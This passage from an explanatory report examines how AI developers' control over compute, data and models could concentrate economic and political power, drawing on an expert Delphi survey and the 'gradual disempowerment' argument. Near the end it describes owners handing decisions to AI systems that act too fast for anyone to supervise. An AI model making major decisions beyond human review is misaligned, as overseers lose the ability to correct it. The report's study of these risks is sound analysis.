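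Firms could instead share jointly owned machines. Companies' own AI chips often sit idle, so a pool would need fewer chips than its members would need separately. Calder should choose partners that are busy at different times, such as an accounting firm or a retailer, because after a hailstorm every home insurer in the region would need the machines on the same morning.

The main argument against public compute is that a government that ran Calder's machines could refuse service too. The government that ordered Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 could then have suspended it without ordering a private company to act. Public machines also age quickly, and legislators may not pay to replace them every few years. They are better as a reserve than as a sole supplier.

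### Limits on the use of customers' data

A ban on training on customers' files would change little for Calder, because its contract already contains one. Such a ban would not cover billing records and usage statistics. This gap matters because the cloud company in the FTC's documents watched its partner's revenue without needing to read any prompts.

European law already restricts how some platforms use their business customers' data. In December 2022, Amazon promised the European Commission that it would stop using independent sellers' private data to compete with them. The Digital Markets Act has since imposed a similar ban on platforms designated as gatekeepers. When the Commission opened its cloud investigations in November 2025, it had not designated any AI developer's API, so an insurer, for example, could not rely on the ban against the company supplying its AI model.

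In the United States, FTC staff warned in February 2024 that quietly rewriting terms of service to use more customer data could be unfair or deceptive. This position protects customers when a supplier breaks its promises about their data, but it does not require suppliers to make such promises.

A rule for AI developers could allow staff to use customers' records for billing, security and capacity planning, but bar teams that design competing products from seeing those records. Breaches would be hard to prove, because a manager who has seen that insurers' spending doubled cannot forget it when the company discusses new products. Large developers could at least separate the teams and log who opens which records, but in a start-up with 30 employees, the same person may handle billing and design products.

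### The case for leaving owners alone

Competition has sometimes changed suppliers' terms faster than any regulator, as when Anthropic relaxed its 30-day data rule after OpenAI announced an alternative. Prices and market shares among the leading suppliers also change quickly. Marciniak argues that newcomers can still enter because of cheaper inference, smaller models, open weights and rented cloud capacity, although he does not think these remove the dependence on chips and large clouds.

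This is a strong argument against setting prices or breaking companies up now. It is weaker on sudden refusals, because competition between suppliers did not stop Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf within days. Competition also helps large customers, such as the banks that negotiated over data retention, before it helps Calder.

Rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain. Ferguson sees AI as possibly the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, and fears that hasty regulation would stifle it. After Congress extended railway-style regulation to American truckers in 1935, established firms used the licensing system to keep newcomers out until Congress relaxed it in 1980. A compliance programme costing 5 million dollars a year would take 10 percent of revenue at an AI developer earning 50 million, but only 0.01 percent at one earning 50 billion.

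Regulators can avoid much of this by applying rules only to firms they have designated as powerful, as the British and European systems do. But designation takes so long that a supplier could withdraw several generations of models before any rule binds it. The CMA's cloud inquiry began in October 2023, and more than three years later neither Amazon nor Microsoft faces a binding British conduct rule for its cloud. If the CMA designates Microsoft's business software in February 2027, it will still have to consult on each rule before imposing it.

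## Long-run arguments and expert judgement

OpenAI and Anthropic can already cut off customers within days or weeks, and contracts, court rulings and market data show fairly well how much power they have today. Nobody has data from an economy where AI does most of the work, so the evidence on how much power AI owners would have in one consists of arguments, comparisons with oil states and old monopolies, and expert opinion.

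### A panel of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. One was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", in which AI concentrates power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful AI systems.

The researchers recruited panellists through their own database, participants' suggestions of colleagues, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey.

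The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers in between. In September 2025, the panellists gave ratings and optional reasons. In October and November, they saw how the others had answered and could change their own answers. Fifty-eight panellists did not finish all three rounds.

Each panellist rated severity by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. They did this once assuming no new measures against AI risks and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones. Without new measures, they gave power centralization an average severity of 3.47 out of 5 and an 18.0 percent chance of catastrophic harm (95 percent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8). With the measures, they put that chance at 11 percent. All the panellists could also name three top concerns,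 and 23.5 percent included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

"Catastrophic" covered authoritarian lock-in and more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of 100 billion dollars, so the 18 percent is not the probability that a few AI companies end up running the world. One panellist, commenting on unemployment, pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of 100,000 dollars would reach the financial threshold, even in a future that went well overall.

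The panellists also pictured different scenarios. One described large companies squeezing out AI start-ups, at a cost to their investors. Another described AI companies so rich that they bought up land and housing, which ordinary people would experience as a cost-of-living crisis.

Panellists rated severity only in their own fields, and only 80 of the 272 claimed expertise in power centralization. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Repeated rounds can clear up misunderstandings but can't supply missing facts. The panel disagreed more about power centralization than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime.

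The survey is good evidence that many specialists take the danger seriously, but their ratings are a weak guide to how likely the danger is and don't show how owning AI would turn into lasting power.

### The argument in four steps

1. Firms replace workers with AI systems, many of which belong to other companies.
2. Workers lose the bargaining power they had because employers and governments needed them.
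3. States come to depend on the owners of AI for revenue and services.
4. Owners turn economic power into political power, and use it to protect what they own.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence this way without any AI system rebelling. Drago and Laine make a similar case in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) and say more about why states would stop investing in their citizens. Zingales gives the fullest account of the last step in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), which is about large companies in general.

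### Workers whom nobody needs

Earlier machines took over some tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person has to decide which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could do the rest too, and that firms which keep people in charge will lose business to firms that don't. Workers and employers who expect this will invest less in training, which makes AI more likely to replace workers.

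Drago and Laine add that people with money have always had trouble buying talent, because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often attached to their own projects. By contrast, they say, anyone who can pay for the computers can copy an AI that does research. They quote one guess that wages have roughly a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence level before 2045.

Like Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model of centralisation, this step assumes that AI will be able to do nearly all cognitive work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for taking uninterrupted technological progress for granted. Progress has been fast so far, but Drago and Laine themselves expect the limits of robotics to delay the change in physical work. Allianz Partners is keeping more than nine in ten of its jobs, so even in insurance the first step is far from complete.

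The second step follows fairly directly from the first. Technology companies gave their engineers free meals and laundry service because the engineers could leave, whereas Calder Mutual's 360 former claims handlers can no longer threaten to strike.

One objection is that firms need customers, and people without an income don't buy home insurance. Drago and Laine reply that companies could trade mainly with one another, so Calder might insure data centres instead. This is possible, but Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 percent of American GDP. Until that changes, many companies have a reason to want ordinary people to have money.

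#### Who gets the savings?

If developers compete, most of the gains might go to buyers. If Calder's 360 handlers each cost 60,000 dollars a year, replacing them saves 21.6 million dollars a year. With several good developers to choose from, Calder might pay 2 million for the AI and keep the other 19.6 million, or pass some of it on to policyholders if other insurers cut their prices. A developer with no competitors could demand most of the 21.6 million.

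This is a strong reply to the fear that a few developers will collect all the profits. It offers much less reassurance to the handlers, who lose their wages in both cases and gain only what they save on insurance. Competition also forces every insurer to cut staff as fast as its rivals do, which makes the first step more likely.

The profits might also go to whoever owns the things AI cannot make more of. Drago and Laine expect landlords and energy companies to earn more than ever, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI companies could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If AI models are cheap and electricity is scarce, a power company could profit more than an AI developer.

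Some of this scarcity may be temporary. Akimitsu finds that for every mineral with reported reserves, the reserves are more widely spread than refining, so governments could make refining less concentrated by building refineries elsewhere. The supply of good land near a city is harder to increase, although many households own some. Scarce inputs therefore change which owners gain, but they help people without property only if the owners need workers or pay taxes.

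### States that live on AI revenue

Drago and Laine compare the future with "rentier states", which live on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing their people's work. Educated people earn more, so a government that depends on taxing wages gains much more from good schools than one that depends on oil.

As a rough test, Drago and Laine say the curse will be taking hold when other states' accounts look more like those of Norway, which gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75 percent. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of the average revenue of states in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

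Suppose a state raises 100 billion dollars a year, including 11.5 billion from corporate taxes and 50 billion from taxes on work. If AI halved the taxes on work and companies made up the difference, the corporate share would rise to 36.5 percent, above Norway's share from oil. But the test doesn't account for how many companies pay. A state could risk annoying any one of 10,000 firms that paid this money, but not any one of three developers.

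Norway also shows that dependence on a resource need not ruin a country. Its oil fund is worth more than 300,000 dollars per person, and its people are among the best off in the world. Drago and Laine reply that Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. They cite research finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil but that those already quite democratic did not, which is somewhat reassuring for today's democracies.

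Living conditions also vary widely among autocracies. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while the figure quoted for Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109. One explanation is that Oman's rulers feared a revolt and bought support with public services. Drago and Laine doubt this would happen again, because a ruler with AI surveillance and autonomous drones would have less reason to fear a revolt.

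Pensioners are a partial counterexample to this step. They do little paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies court them because they vote. However, pensioners live in states that still need other people to work, so their position doesn't show what would happen if states needed almost no workers.

#### Taxing or seizing the owners

States can tax owners heavily or take their companies. Drago and Laine fear that a country which taxed AI to support its citizens would fall behind countries that did not. The danger seems greater than with oil fields, which cannot be moved, because a developer can build its next data centre in another country.

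Seizure could become easier as AI improves. A government that took over a developer today would get the model weights but might lose the researchers who know how to make better models. If AI did most of the research, the government would need fewer researchers. It could also run the machines itself, as long as it controlled the territory they were in. Germany, for example, could tax a German insurer such as Allianz, but it could not seize a model in an American data centre.

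Kulveit and colleagues raise a different objection, that people who live on payments from the state are under its economic power and lose the power over it that came from funding it. Taxing the owners would solve the income problem but leave people more dependent on good government. This objection is convincing about power, but somebody who can't afford food would still be much better off with the payments.

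### Money, politics and more money

Zingales describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the banking family that ruled Florence, in which companies use money to gain political power and political power to make more money. He argues that market power gives a company both the means and a motive to seek political influence. The motive is fear, because a very profitable monopoly is an attractive target for politicians. According to ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, a democratic government can justify seizing a monopoly as a way to correct the market. The threat of seizure may therefore push owners to seek influence over the government first.

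The East India Company received a 15-year trading monopoly from the English Crown in 1600. It kept extending its privileges through lobbying, bribes and a loan of 3.2 million pounds to the Treasury, and held the last of them, its monopoly on tea, until 1833.

Modern companies need not spend much to gain political influence. Google spent 16 million dollars on lobbying in 2014, or 0.02 percent of its revenue. Zingales thinks the prospect of a well-paid job after leaving office can influence officials more than a donation, and that only companies likely to stay powerful can credibly promise one. He also cites a finding that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied. These banks may also differ from the rest in other ways, so the finding does not prove that lobbying caused the leniency.

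The United States has shown that the circle can be broken. It banned companies from giving money directly to federal candidates in 1907, strengthened antitrust law in 1914 and broke up large banking and utility groups in the 1930s. Zingales says it took about four decades of painful reform to restore the balance. Those reformers worked in an economy that needed millions of workers, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, future reformers would have less bargaining power.

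AIER, an American free-market think tank, objects that Zingales overlooks the possibility of governments controlling companies in practice without owning them. In 2026 the American government took Fable 5 offline worldwide with a single order, which supports this objection and shows that the state can currently overrule an AI developer. Zingales thinks a state that is too weak will let companies write the rules, but he would not want the state to win every time either, because he thinks one that is too strong will take what companies earn.

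### Would shareholders or owners be in charge?

If most people held shares in AI companies, they could live on profits instead of wages. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay well off through share ownership or redistribution, but call this outcome "relative disempowerment" because AI would still make more and more of the economic decisions.

Replacing wages with payouts from a public fund would take a lot of shares. If Norway's sovereign wealth fund paid out 3 percent a year, each person would get about 9,000 dollars, far below a Norwegian wage. A fund that owned much of a booming AI industry might pay several times more, but most countries have nothing like Norway's fund to start from.

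Owning shares also doesn't guarantee a say in how a company is run. The founders of Anthropic control most votes through a single special share. Zingales notes that even where ordinary shareholders can vote, board members of large American companies rarely lose their seats. Spreading shares widely is therefore a good way to address poverty, but it would do little about concentrated control unless the shares come with votes that people can use together.

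The owners' control is also uncertain. Drago and Laine expect people to remain in charge of the most powerful companies, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think owners may gradually hand their decisions to AI systems that work too fast for anyone to supervise, because owners who don't will lose to competitors who do. Calder already lets its agents approve most payments. Anthropic's rule that a qualified person must review refused claims keeps people involved in those decisions, but it will last only as long as customers accept the cost.

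### Facts that would favour each side

| Issue | Would favour the argument | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Laid-off workers stay out of work or take much lower pay | They find new jobs at similar pay |
| Profits | Developers' margins rise and customers can't leave | Prices keep falling and customers switch easily |
| State revenue | A few AI companies pay a large share of all taxes | Taxes still come from many firms and from wages |
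| Politics | Governments drop cases or rules after owners object | Governments pass and enforce rules that owners oppose |
| Control | AI systems make major decisions that nobody reviews | People regularly overrule them |

The share of national income that goes to workers is worth watching but hard to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues say it has stayed at around 60 percent in the United States for over a century. Zingales cites research that found a decline, with pure profits rising from 2 percent of GDP in 1984 to 16 percent in 2014. The decline was larger in industries that had become more concentrated, which suggests that market power can reduce workers' share even without AI. A fall in workers' share in competitive industries that use AI heavily would be better evidence for the first step.

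Kulveit and colleagues therefore want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and to track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much they spend without supervision. Such figures would be most useful early, while workers could still strike and governments still relied on their taxes.
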